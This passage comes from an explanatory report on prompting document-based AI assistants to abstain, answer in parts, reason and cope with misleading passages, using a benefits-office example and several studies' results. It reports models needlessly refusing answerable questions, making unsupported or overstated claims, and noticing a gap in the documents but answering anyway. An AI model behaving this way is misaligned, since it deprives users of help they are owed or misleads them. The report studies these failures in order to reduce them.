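Without documents, a model has to judge its own memory, which is a different task from judging whether a passage contains an appeal deadline. The closest evidence with documents suggests the same conclusion. In *PrismRAG*, extra emphasis on saying "I don't know" prevented about two correct answers for each wrong one. So if an assistant refuses the wrong questions, strengthening or weakening the warning is unlikely to help much, and better passages or another model may help more.

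### Taking the decision out of the prompt

The sufficiency check can also run separately, before or after the model answers. Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical formula to compute a risk score from a second model's sufficiency label and the answering model's confidence in its own answer. The system abstained when the score was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent in the better cases, but made no difference for Gemma on Musique. A developer can adjust the threshold in small steps, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt.

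They didn't make the model abstain whenever the context was insufficient, because leading models still answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, and for others the model already knew the missing fact. A benefits office doesn't need those answers, since no page supports them, so it may be better off with a model that always abstains when the context is insufficient. That rule would still fail when the model checking the context misjudged whether it was sufficient.

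Setiawan tried a check that doesn't need a second model. The system asked the same question again without documents and abstained if the two answers conflicted. This reduced answers from misleading context to 13.3 percent, but it also reduced the answer rate with supportive context to 33.4 percent. A variant that used a small classifier to look for passages contradicting the remembered answer had rates of 14.0 and 54.7 percent, respectively. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tests, not remedies. Both give the model's memory priority over the documents, which is the wrong order for an office whose rules change. If the appeal period drops from 30 days to 14, a system whose model learned the 30-day period would reject the correct document.

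### Permission, phrasing and position

An instruction can permit a refusal ("you may say that the passages don't cover this") or require one ("if the passages don't cover this, say so"). Setiawan and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili both compared prompts containing a requirement with prompts containing no refusal instruction, so their results can't show whether a permission would do better. A requirement is easier to test because a model that guesses has clearly broken the instruction, whereas a model that is only permitted to refuse can guess and still follow the prompt.

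Prompts also differ in when they tell the model to refuse. Setiawan has the model refuse if the context lacks enough information. Joren and colleagues told Mistral to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, a condition that concerns the model's own knowledge, as does the one in LangChain's default prompt. Neither study compared the two conditions.

Software can count a fixed phrase without a judge model, and it can count Setiawan's "abstain" field the same way. But a phrase such as "Not mentioned in the text or story" doesn't tell the resident what to do next, and a rule that the answer must be empty leaves no room for the part of a question that the documents do cover. Software could instead read a separate field and show the resident an ordinary sentence. These reasons for preferring one format to another are not measured effects, since both studies kept the format of the refusal constant.

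Neither study compared different positions for the refusal sentence. Setiawan put it after the passages and the question, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put theirs after the story and all 30 questions. Both placements follow Google's advice to put the main restrictions last.

For a question that the office's pages either answer or don't, a reasonable first draft of the prompt would be: "Answer from the passages and from what follows directly from them. If they don't contain the answer, say that our pages don't cover it and give the office's phone number. Do not estimate." This allows ordinary inferences, makes refusal depend on what the passages contain, and uses one plain prohibition instead of many warnings. It should be tested against a version without the last two sentences, because a model like Qwen2.5 may already abstain when it should, in which case the extra instructions can only make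 it refuse questions it would have answered.

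## Questions that the documents answer only in part

People often ask several things at once. Suppose the couple writes to the benefits office, "How much heating allowance do we get, when do you pay it, and how long do we have to appeal?" The office's pages give the amount and the payment months but not the appeal deadline. A model that can only answer the whole question or refuse it must either invent a deadline or withhold the other two answers.

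A better reply gives the amount and the months and says that the documents don't give the deadline. This is a form of partial abstention, in which the model answers the parts that the documents cover and declines the rest.

Most tests can't reward such a reply because they give each question a single score. Joren and colleagues classify context as insufficient if it covers only part of what a question needs, so an assistant that refused whenever the context was insufficient would refuse to answer any of the couple's question.

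### Thirty cases with known gaps

Mohammadi used five scenarios, each with a three-part question, and scored each part separately. In one, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score is needed, and whether a 70 percent average is enough. The others concern the health surcharge for UK visas, the cost of a master's degree, the rights of a spouse and children, and software that applies for jobs automatically.

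Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference material for each question. Three versions each cover one part of the question, one covers parts one and two, one covers parts one and three, and one covers all three. The resulting 30 cases have 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times under each prompt, which gave 450 parts to score per model and prompt.

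The incomplete versions were meant to tempt the model into a conclusion about a part of the question that the documents don't cover. In one version of the health surcharge case, the documents state that the family must pay the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement to public healthcare as the main visa holder, but not what the payment buys. A model can easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family once they have paid.

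A model can also mistake missing information for a negative answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing. The benefits office's assistant would make the same mistake if it told the couple that they can't appeal because no page mentions appeals.

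### One verdict for each part

A judge model read the material, the question and the answer, and gave each part one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the material alone |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds or strengthens a claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Doesn't answer |
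| Correct withholding | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Makes a claim anyway |
| Refusal | Yes or no | Declines on safety or policy grounds |

An added claim counts against the answer even if it is true or hedged. Advice is acceptable unless it states a fact. Mohammadi excludes refusals from the other rates because a model that often refused on safety grounds would otherwise appear faithful to its sources.

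Suppose the admissions material says that the university accepts three-year degrees from abroad and that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but doesn't mention grades. The answer below is an invented example to show how the verdicts work.

| Part | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | "Yes, your three-year degree qualifies." | Correct answer |
| English score | "You need 6.5." | Answer plus claim |
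| Grades | "I don't have the grade requirement, but 70 percent is usually enough." | Unsupported claim |

The English score is wrong for any programme that requires a score other than 6.5. The remark about grades begins like an abstention, but the student will remember the 70 percent figure.

Mohammadi's overall score, boundary accuracy, is the share of parts that the model correctly answers or correctly withholds. This answer scores 1/3. A refusal of the whole question would also score 1/3, since it correctly withholds the grades but needlessly withholds the degree and the English score. If the model restored the word "most" but still guessed about grades, it would score 2/3. An assistant that invents things can therefore score higher than one that refuses, so an office that fears invented deadlines should look at unsupported claims separately.

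### What the added instruction changed

The default prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and included the reference material, but didn't explain how to use it. The other prompt added "Answer only from the reference material above" and an instruction to "say so for that part" if the material didn't cover part of the question. The table shows each result without and with these added instructions, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5.

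| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, share of uncovered parts | 71%, 0% | 90%, 6% |
| Added or strengthened claims, share of covered parts | 25%, 2% | 26%, 8% |
| Needlessly withheld, share of covered parts | 0%, 0% | 1%, 7% |
| Boundary accuracy | 54%, 99% | 44%, 87% |

Both models could mostly leave unanswered what the documents didn't cover, but they rarely did so until the prompt told them to. For Llama, adding this instruction prevented about 150 unsupported claims over the whole run and caused about 15 needless omissions. It also reduced Llama's refusals from 12 to 2 percent of all parts.

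Llama lost a similar share of its answers on good passages when Setiawan's instruction told it to refuse the whole answer, so there is no sign that refusing by part makes a small model less prone to needless refusals. But a needless refusal by part does less damage, because the reader loses only that part of the answer.

The large drop in unsupported claims may be due largely to the test material. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, the models told to reply "unanswerable" still answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of the questions whose documents were insufficient. Mohammadi used short material and designed the three parts of each question to require different knowledge, so the gaps were probably easier to notice. Mohammadi also didn't test an instruction to refuse the whole question, or the restriction without the request to name the gap, so the results can't show whether the restriction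 or the request caused the drop.

The scores also don't show whether the models told the reader about the gaps. They count silence, a referral elsewhere and "I don't know" as correct withholding. A reply that gave the couple the amount and the months but ignored their question about appeals would get full marks, yet the couple might conclude that there is no deadline for appealing.

A single author wrote all the cases, and the dataset is small. Claude made no unsupported claims on 40 distinct question parts that the documents did not cover, each sampled five times. Even if those 40 parts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. Claude's boundary accuracy of 99 percent also leaves almost no room to measure improvement from a better model or wording. Mohammadi suggests adding harder cases, such as answers that must combine two pieces of the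 material.

### Answers that are stronger than their source

With the addition in place, the models rarely introduced new facts. Most of the remaining errors made the material sound more definite than it was:

- "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".
- "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No".
- "A lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became "you need explicit consent".

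These errors are more common than the table shows. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stricter judge, scored the same answers, the rate of added or strengthened claims under the instruction was 17 percent for Claude Haiku and 19 percent for Llama.

An instruction to "answer only from the reference material" doesn't clearly forbid dropping the "most", because the 6.5 does come from the material. The mistake is also hard for a reader to notice, because the same number appears in the source.

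Mohammadi notes that the models often strengthened a claim by reducing it to yes or no. At least seven of the 15 question parts are yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for a qualifier such as "many". For example, "No" sounds like a complete answer to "Can I use a bot on job sites?" The form of the questions is a plausible cause, but the test didn't compare them with open versions of the same questions. The prompt's writer can't control how users phrase their questions, but can at least avoid asking for a yes or no at the start of every answer.

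Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. In one trial, for example, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as effective and safe for such patients.

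Asking for accuracy led most models to write more summaries with generalised conclusions. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had such a conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

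Across all the models, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95 percent interval 1.11 to 3.26), and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. The odds were 76 percent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

These counts include changes from past to present tense, which would often be harmless in an answer about benefit rules. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling a model to "be accurate" will make it keep qualifiers. An instruction that names the words to keep, such as "most", "may" and "usually", is more specific, but neither study tested one.

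### When the documents give only a broader answer

Documents can also answer a question with less detail than the user wants. The office's page might tell applicants to enclose proof of income without listing which papers count. If a resident asks which papers to send, the page supports only the partial answer "proof of income", and a model that answers "your last three payslips" is guessing.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied this with questions about drugs and diseases. For example, a page says that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, but the expected answer is the more specific "familial hyperlipidemia". The models chose among five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

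To isolate the effect of the broader name, Rayeed and colleagues took 130 pages that named the exact disease. In one version they replaced the disease's name with that of its broader family, and in another they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters guessed more often when the text was related but vague. They abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the deletions, and their rate of wrong answers was 5.1 points higher.

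When the models were then told to choose the sixth option if a page named only a broad category, abstention rose by 15.2 points on such pages. It also rose by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction made the models more cautious in general but not much better at recognising a vague page.

The sixth option gave the models no way to say "hyperlipidemia, but the page doesn't specify which form", which would have been the most useful reply. In a smaller check without options, no model named the exact disease when the page gave only the disease family, but 17.5 to 45.0 percent of answers named the family. So some models will give only as much detail as the page does if the answer format allows it.

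*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a system that splits a finished answer into individual claims, scores its confidence in each, writes less specific versions, and then keeps a suitable version or withholds the claim. When a model answers from supplied documents, that choice should depend on what the passages support. The office's pages support "Send proof of income" but not "You have a limited time to appeal". The claim about appeals is vaguer than "30 days", but it is still unsupported because the pages don't mention appeals.

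### One question with a missing link

Some questions have only one part but depend on several facts. Suppose a user asks where a film's director was born, and the documents name the director but not the birthplace. The documents don't answer any part of the question, but the model can still name the director and say that the birthplace is missing, which gives the user a name to search for.

Search systems often return only some of the documents relevant to a question. *The RAT* (2026) sorts searches by whether they return none, some or all of those documents. On HotpotQA, up to 56 percent of searches returned only some. Models abstained less and succeeded more often as the results went from none to some to all of these documents.

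Several researchers grade evidence more finely than "sufficient" or "insufficient". Mohammadi reports that Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) has five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer, and that models tested on it answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. *SURE-RAG* (2026) builds test cases with full evidence, evidence with a necessary fact removed, text on the right topic that lacks the required connection, and irrelevant text. These gradations are useful for choosing test questions, but *SURE-RAG* labels everything except full evidence "insufficient" when it tests for missing evidence, and Zhang and Wu's benchmark scores only one answer per question.

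### Wording a refusal for each part

An instruction such as "If the passages don't contain the answer, say that our pages don't cover it" doesn't specify what the model should do when someone asks three things and the passages answer two of them. RAGBench's fixed refusal has the same gap.

For questions with several parts, the benefits office could start from this template:

> Answer each part of the question from the passages and what follows directly from them. If the passages don't cover a part, say which part our pages don't cover and give the office's phone number. If they give only a general answer, give that answer and say what it leaves open. Keep conditions and words such as "most", "may" and "usually".

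A good reply to the couple would be, "As a household of two, you will get 310 euros per winter. We pay it in two instalments, in November and February. Our pages don't say how long you have to appeal, so please call the office." The phone number would follow.

The template combines ideas from several studies, none of which tested it as a whole. The office should compare it with the whole-answer wording on real multi-part questions, including some whose parts depend on each other, because Mohammadi's cases avoided those. The scoring should count gaps mentioned in the reply separately from unmentioned ones. If the sentence about qualifiers makes no difference on the office's model, the office can remove it.

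## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

The benefits office's template only works if the model identifies which parts of a question the passages don't answer. Asking the model to reason before it answers may help it do this, but may also lead it to an answer the passages don't support. In RAGBench's case study, asking for reasoning first lowered GPT-4o's hallucination rate but raised GPT-3.5's.

People use "chain of thought" for three different things:

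- Visible reasoning: the prompt asks the model to write out its steps as part of the answer.
- A sufficiency check: the prompt asks the model to decide whether the documents contain the answer before it tries to give one.
- Built-in reasoning: a reasoning model works through the question unprompted. Developers often call this "thinking", and some models let the user switch it off.

### How written steps can help or harm

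Each token a model writes influences the ones that follow. Suppose one page gives a couple's allowance as 310 euros, another says that the office pays half in November and half in February, and a resident asks how much a couple will get in February. A model that first writes down both facts can then easily work out the answer, 155 euros. Similarly, a model that tries to write down a sentence about appeals and finds none is more likely to report that the documents don't cover them.

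Step-by-step reasoning can only help if the model writes it before the answer. When Setiawan asked small models to reason about whether the context was sufficient, they answered from misleading context only slightly less often. One reason may be that the output format lists the decision first and the reasoning last. If the models filled in the fields in that order, they had already decided when they wrote the reasoning.

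Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer, and so more likely to contain an unsupported sentence. It can also lead the model to fill a gap in the documents by inference. For example, a model might write, "The pages don't mention appeals. Public offices usually allow 30 days. The couple therefore has 30 days." The second sentence comes from the model's memory, but the third relies on it as if it were in the documents.

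In an extreme example from *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed the details from a maths problem and left only the question "How many bolts in total does it take?" The reasoning model s1.1 wrote that it needed more context, then guessed that the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

### Visible reasoning when the answer is spread over several passages

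*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (Mohammadi, Moeinian and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 prompt templates on 390 HotpotQA questions from RAGBench. Each question came with documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The table shows the average score and the time per answer for five of the templates.

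| Template | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.768, 1.2 s | 0.785, 0.7 s |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.772, over 1.4 s | 0.831, over 1.2 s |
| Combine the documents and cite each one used | 0.787, over 1.4 s | 0.842, 1.2 s |
| List key facts from each document, connect them, then answer | 0.825, 10.1 s | 0.841, 8.4 s |
| List facts with short quotes, give one sentence of reasoning and a short answer | about 0.75, 9.9 s | about 0.78, 7.1 s |

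The scores in the last row follow from the template's published time and efficiency, which is the score divided by the seconds.

Simply asking the model to think step by step barely changed Qwen's score but raised Gemma's by 0.046. A template that asked for citations and didn't mention reasoning worked slightly better on both models. Qwen gained most from longer templates that spelled out the steps. The best of these scored 0.830 and took about 14 seconds per answer, more than ten times as long as the standard prompt. Gemma's best template scored 0.846 and took 7 seconds per answer, but the citation template scored only 0.004 less in about a sixth of the time.

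More elaborate instructions did not always help. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 14 of the templates themselves by combining several techniques, and half of those scored lower than the standard prompt on Gemma.

The scores combine several qualities, so they can't show whether reasoning added unsupported statements. Logical coherence counts for 20 percent of the score, and an answer may rate higher on it just because it shows its steps.

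The study measured response times but not token counts. On the same hardware, longer response times usually mean more text, so the slow templates probably produced several times as many tokens. But the template with short quotes took about as long as the others even though it should have produced little text, so response time is at best a rough guide to token count.

In *SQuARE*, Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues (2025) tried a different kind of reasoning by asking the model to write three questions of its own about the topic, answer them briefly, and then answer the original question. The table shows how often the final answer contained the reference answer on HotpotQA for three prompts, all of which included retrieved passages.

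| Model | No reasoning request | Step by step | Own questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

GPT-4o answered two or three more questions correctly, which could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, step-by-step reasoning left GPT-4o's score at 92.7 percent, while having it write its own questions raised the score to 96.7 percent. Asking Llama 3.1 8B for ten questions instead of three used more tokens but didn't improve its HotpotQA score.

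Something similar happens without documents. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* that breaking a question into steps improved accuracy less for the most capable models than for others. But when different prompts produced different answers, an error was still likely. An office could ask a question with and without the reasoning request and treat differing answers as a warning sign, though the researchers tested only answers from memory.

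### Reasoning with citations

For someone worried about unsupported statements, the more relevant question is whether reasoning ties the answer more closely to the documents. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, measured this on six open models. A worked example in the prompt showed the model how to:

1. judge which documents are relevant to the question;
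2. write a statement from each relevant document and cite it;
3. merge statements that say the same thing;
4. put the remaining statements in order as the answer.

They scored correctness, citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited documents fully support, so it is close to faithfulness. Citation precision falls when documents cited for a statement don't help support it.

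With three retrieved documents, step-by-step reasoning raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's correctness from 39.4 to 43.9 percent, its citation recall from 62.7 to 70.2 and its citation precision from 58.4 to 69.8. Ji and colleagues also tested summaries, extracts and hand-picked documents. Across all four conditions, reasoning improved this model's citation recall more reliably than its correctness. Recall rose by 6 to 8 points, while the change in correctness ranged from a tiny loss to a gain of 4.5 points.

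Some of the gain in citation recall may come from another part of the method, which added citations to statements that had none. Such statements made up less than 5 percent of the total, so this step can't explain the whole gain. The models are also old, and newer ones may cite well without a worked example.

### Quoting before answering

A prompt can also ask the model to copy the relevant passages first and then answer from the copies. For the couple's question, the benefits office's assistant might write:

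> Amount: "Households of two or more receive 310 euros per winter."
> Payment: "The office pays in two instalments, in November and February."
> Appeal: no passage found.

Copying puts the relevant text right before the answer and leaves a visible blank where the documents contain nothing to copy. Ordinary software can also check whether each quotation appears word for word in the passages, but not whether it answers the question. If, under "Appeal", the model copied the sentence about the application deadline, the quotation would pass the check but the answer would still be wrong.

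The evidence on quoting is limited because none of these studies compared two prompts that differed only in whether the model quoted first. In the 24-template comparison, the template with short quotes scored slightly lower than the standard prompt on both small models. But it also restricted the reasoning to one sentence and required a very short answer, either of which could have lowered its score. The template that listed key facts without quoting them did much better. RAGBench's chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning and quotations together.

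An office can run that comparison itself by using the same prompt with and without the copying step. Questions whose answers are partly missing from the documents would be the most informative, because a visible blank should help most with those.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Built-in reasoning may have the opposite effect from a well-designed copying step. AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or lack a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. They counted caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions.

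Two of the reasoning models were ordinary models given extra training in reasoning. The table compares each pair, with the ordinary model's result first.

| Models | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66%, 46% | 78%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, s1.1 | 71%, 43% | 75%, 80% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 24 percent, is the average of these two drops in percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, the drop is about a third. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better, with a recall of 66 percent, close to GPT-4o's 69. So training a model to reason doesn't always leave it poor at abstaining.

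Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy rose with more tokens, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

Most of AbstentionBench does not test answering from supplied documents. The closest datasets are SQuAD 2.0, which supplies a paragraph; MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages; and QASPER, which supplies a research paper. The average drop of 24 points also includes questions about unsolved problems and personal opinions, so it is a poor estimate for an assistant that answers from documents. The test of longer reasoning used only maths and science questions.

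### Built-in reasoning with documents in the prompt

More recently, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning with documents in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They asked each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with the key information removed, blurred or replaced. The prompt told models to use only the context and to say "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Each of the twelve Qwen models ran with thinking off and with thinking on. The table shows five of them, with the result for thinking off first.

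| Model | Answered with insufficient context | Abstained with sufficient context | Correct with sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4%, 41.2% | 26.6%, 6.2% | 64.2%, 76.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.8%, 56.4% | 8.1%, 4.0% | 78.2%, 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.1%, 17.3% | 5.6%, 8.6% | 79.5%, 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.4%, 53.5% | 5.6%, 3.4% | 78.8%, 77.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.9%, 56.6% | 6.4%, 2.1% | 78.5%, 81.4% |

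Thinking made ten of the twelve models answer more often when they should have abstained. It also usually reduced needless refusals. This helped Qwen3 8B, which had refused more than a quarter of the answerable questions. The larger models already made few needless refusals, so thinking mostly added unsupported answers. When a question required several facts and one was missing, Qwen3.6 with thinking on still answered 79 percent of the time.

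The break-even formula for refusal instructions also applies here. Switching thinking off on Qwen3.6 reduces correct answers by 2.9 points (l) and unsupported answers by 28.7 points (g). If losing a correct answer is as bad as giving an unsupported one, switching thinking off is better when more than about 9 percent of questions have no answer in the documents. If an unsupported answer is five times as bad, the threshold is 2 percent.

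Thinking can also reduce unsupported answers. Qwen3.5 9B gave about half as many with thinking on. It answered correctly with sufficient context and abstained without it on 64 percent of questions, the best combined result among the 39 models in the study. The results don't explain why it differs so much from the larger and smaller models in its family.

Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the models had learned them in training, which is less likely with a town's own allowance rates.

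Thakur and colleagues switched thinking on and off for 13 models in their Minecraft test. With five retrieved passages, thinking raised the rate of correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points for six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven. The table gives results for four of the models, again with thinking off first.

| Model | Correctly abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
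|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0%, 63.4% | 64.4%, 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0%, 15.6% | 77.2%, 76.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3%, 65.0% | 69.5%, 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7%, 73.7% | 56.8%, 69.7% |

Thinking improved both results for Qwen3 8B and worsened both for Qwen3.5 27B. For Gemini, it improved one and worsened the other. Gemini attempted 79 percent of the answerable questions without thinking and 96 percent with it.

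Thinking made Qwen3 8B abstain less often in Zhang and colleagues' test but more often in the Minecraft test. Unlike the first test, the Minecraft test lets models use their own knowledge and doesn't count premise denials as abstentions. Zhang and colleagues also prompted the model to include reasoning in its answer, so even with thinking off, it may have reasoned before deciding whether to abstain. Whatever the cause, a result for one prompt and one kind of document doesn't predict what thinking will do with another.

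### Noticing a gap without acting on it

Reasoning models that fail to abstain have often detected the problem with the question. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such models identify missing information early but keep reasoning at length on questions they should decline. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) suggests that this happens because developers train these models to solve problems, often on the assumption that every problem has a solution.

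A model asked only to check whether the documents are sufficient may find a gap and answer anyway, so the prompt should also say what to do if they aren't. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a system prompt that described several situations in which the model should withhold an answer. It told the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification if a question was unclear or rested on a wrong assumption.

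This prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with no significant increase in needless abstentions. The published charts show the direction more clearly than the size of the gain. The prompt also contained unrelated instructions about images, stereotypes and personal opinions, so the description of when to abstain may not account for all of the gain.

For the benefits office, one way to connect the check to the answer is to add this before the rest of the template:

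> For each part of the question, first copy the sentences that answer it, or write "none". If you wrote "none", say that our pages don't cover that part, and don't answer it from general knowledge.

This wording is untested. The office should check that it doesn't stop the model from making ordinary inferences.

### Should the reasoning count as part of the answer?

If residents see the reasoning, the office should score it. An invented 30-day period can mislead them even if the final sentence says that the deadline is unknown. If the software shows only the final answer, only that answer should count towards the hallucination rate and completeness score. If the hidden reasoning also counted, quotations in it could inflate the completeness score, as they may have done in RAGBench's case study.

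Scoring the reasoning along with the final answer can change the results. Fleischer and colleagues extracted the final answer before scoring it, because the reasoning behind a wrong answer sometimes contained the right phrase. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it recorded more abstentions, but a larger share of them were on questions the model should have answered. Reasoning can include a doubt such as "Wait, is this enough?" even when the model does not decline to answer.

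Most public services would probably do best to have the model write its reasoning in a separate field before the answer, hide that field from residents, and keep it in the records. Staff can then see whether a wrong answer came from a missed passage, a bad inference, or a gap that was flagged in the reasoning but disregarded in the answer.

A comparison of prompts should also record how many tokens the model writes, including any hidden reasoning the provider charges for.

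### Does the request help a model that already reasons?

None of these studies tested a reasoning model with and without a request for visible reasoning while keeping everything else the same, so they don't directly show what effect the request has. GPT-4o, which doesn't have built-in reasoning, gained less from such requests than small models did, at least on HotpotQA. A general "think step by step" therefore seems unlikely to add much for a model that already does so, though it will probably make the visible answer longer.

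Specifically asking the model to copy its evidence may still be useful. A model with built-in reasoning doesn't necessarily look for a sentence that supports each part of its answer, and the results from Qwen3.6 suggest that it often answers even when that sentence is missing. The copied evidence also gives the office something to inspect.

The amount of built-in reasoning also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning on a set of maths problems, but only 3,762 when the prompt also contained a long input. With thinking off, its answers shrank much less, from 1,664 to 1,348 tokens. Maths problems are very different from benefit rules, but an office that tests a reasoning model on two short passages shouldn't assume it will check twenty long ones as carefully.

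If the model allows thinking to be switched on and off, the office should test both settings with and without the copying step, using the same questions each time. A general request to think step by step is worth testing mainly when thinking is off.

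## Documents that are false, contradictory or about something else

The copying step suggested for the benefits office has the model write "none" if no passage answers part of a question. But the model will find a sentence to copy if the documents include an outdated page that lists 310 euros for couples, or the neighbouring town's page. All the instructions so far depend on whether the documents contain an answer, and a clearly written wrong passage contains one. This is why the models in Setiawan's test often repeated a planted falsehood even when the prompt instructed them to abstain if the context was insufficient.

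Misleading context of this kind is either false or off-scope, meaning true but about another time, place or entity. Which one it is can depend on whether the statement includes a date. If a council has raised its rate since winter 2025, "Couples receive 310 euros" is now false, while "In winter 2025, couples received 310 euros" is still true but off-scope for a question about this winter.

### One question with three passages

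Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared false and off-scope passages on the same 959 multiple-choice questions. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997. Its three passages are one sentence each:

| Passage | Date it gives | Hourly wage it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 January 1997 | $4.25 |
| False | 1 January 1997 | $5.15 |
| Off-scope | 1 January 1998 | $5.15 |

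The false and off-scope passages point to the same wrong answer, so any difference in their effect can't come from one answer being more tempting. In other questions, the off-scope passage is about another place or something with the same name. For example, Ohio has two Adams Townships in different counties, one with 2,091 people and the other with 790. Each question offers the right answer, the planted wrong answer, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

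Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and switched off thinking in the models that had it. The basic prompt didn't say how to use the passages. For most results, they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage (between 388 and 512 per model), so a wrong answer shows that the passage changed the model's answer.

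| Passages supplied | Answers that switched to the planted wrong option |
|---|---|
| Off-scope alone | 29.3% |
| False alone | 75.4% |
| Correct and off-scope, average of both orders | 0.9% |
| Correct and false, average of both orders | 21.0% |
| Correct first, then false | 3.9% |
| False first, then correct | 38.1% |

One model, OLMo 2 13B, raises the first figure a good deal. It chose the planted answer on 72.8 percent of questions when given only the off-scope passage, compared with an average of 20.6 percent for the other five models. Questions about things that share a name were the hardest, with an average rate of 73.6 percent, so an office that runs two schemes with similar names should include both in its tests.

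Adding the correct passage nearly eliminated the effect of the off-scope one, probably because the two don't contradict each other. Nebraska had one minimum wage in 1997 and another in 1998, so the model only has to pick the passage that matches the year in the question. When a correct and a false passage give different figures for 1997, nothing in either shows which is wrong. Better search should therefore reduce errors caused by the neighbouring town's page, but it should help much less with errors caused by the benefits office's own outdated page.

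### The first passage had an advantage

All six models chose the planted answer more often when the false passage came first. Qwen3 14B chose it 0.4 percent of the time when the correct passage came first and 51.5 percent of the time when the false one did. The passages followed the question in this prompt, so the effect could come from the false passage being first or from it being closest to the question. A prompt that puts the question last might favour the last passage instead.

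Search systems usually put the passage closest to the question first, and an outdated page can be just as close as a current one.

These rates may also be too low for local rules, such as a small town's heating allowance, which a model would not already know. In a check on 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders, which suggests firmer knowledge. The rate of planted answers fell from 27.7 to 18.4 percent for off-scope passages and from 71.1 to 55.3 percent for false ones, so knowing the answer gives a model some protection.

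### Noticing that a passage doesn't apply

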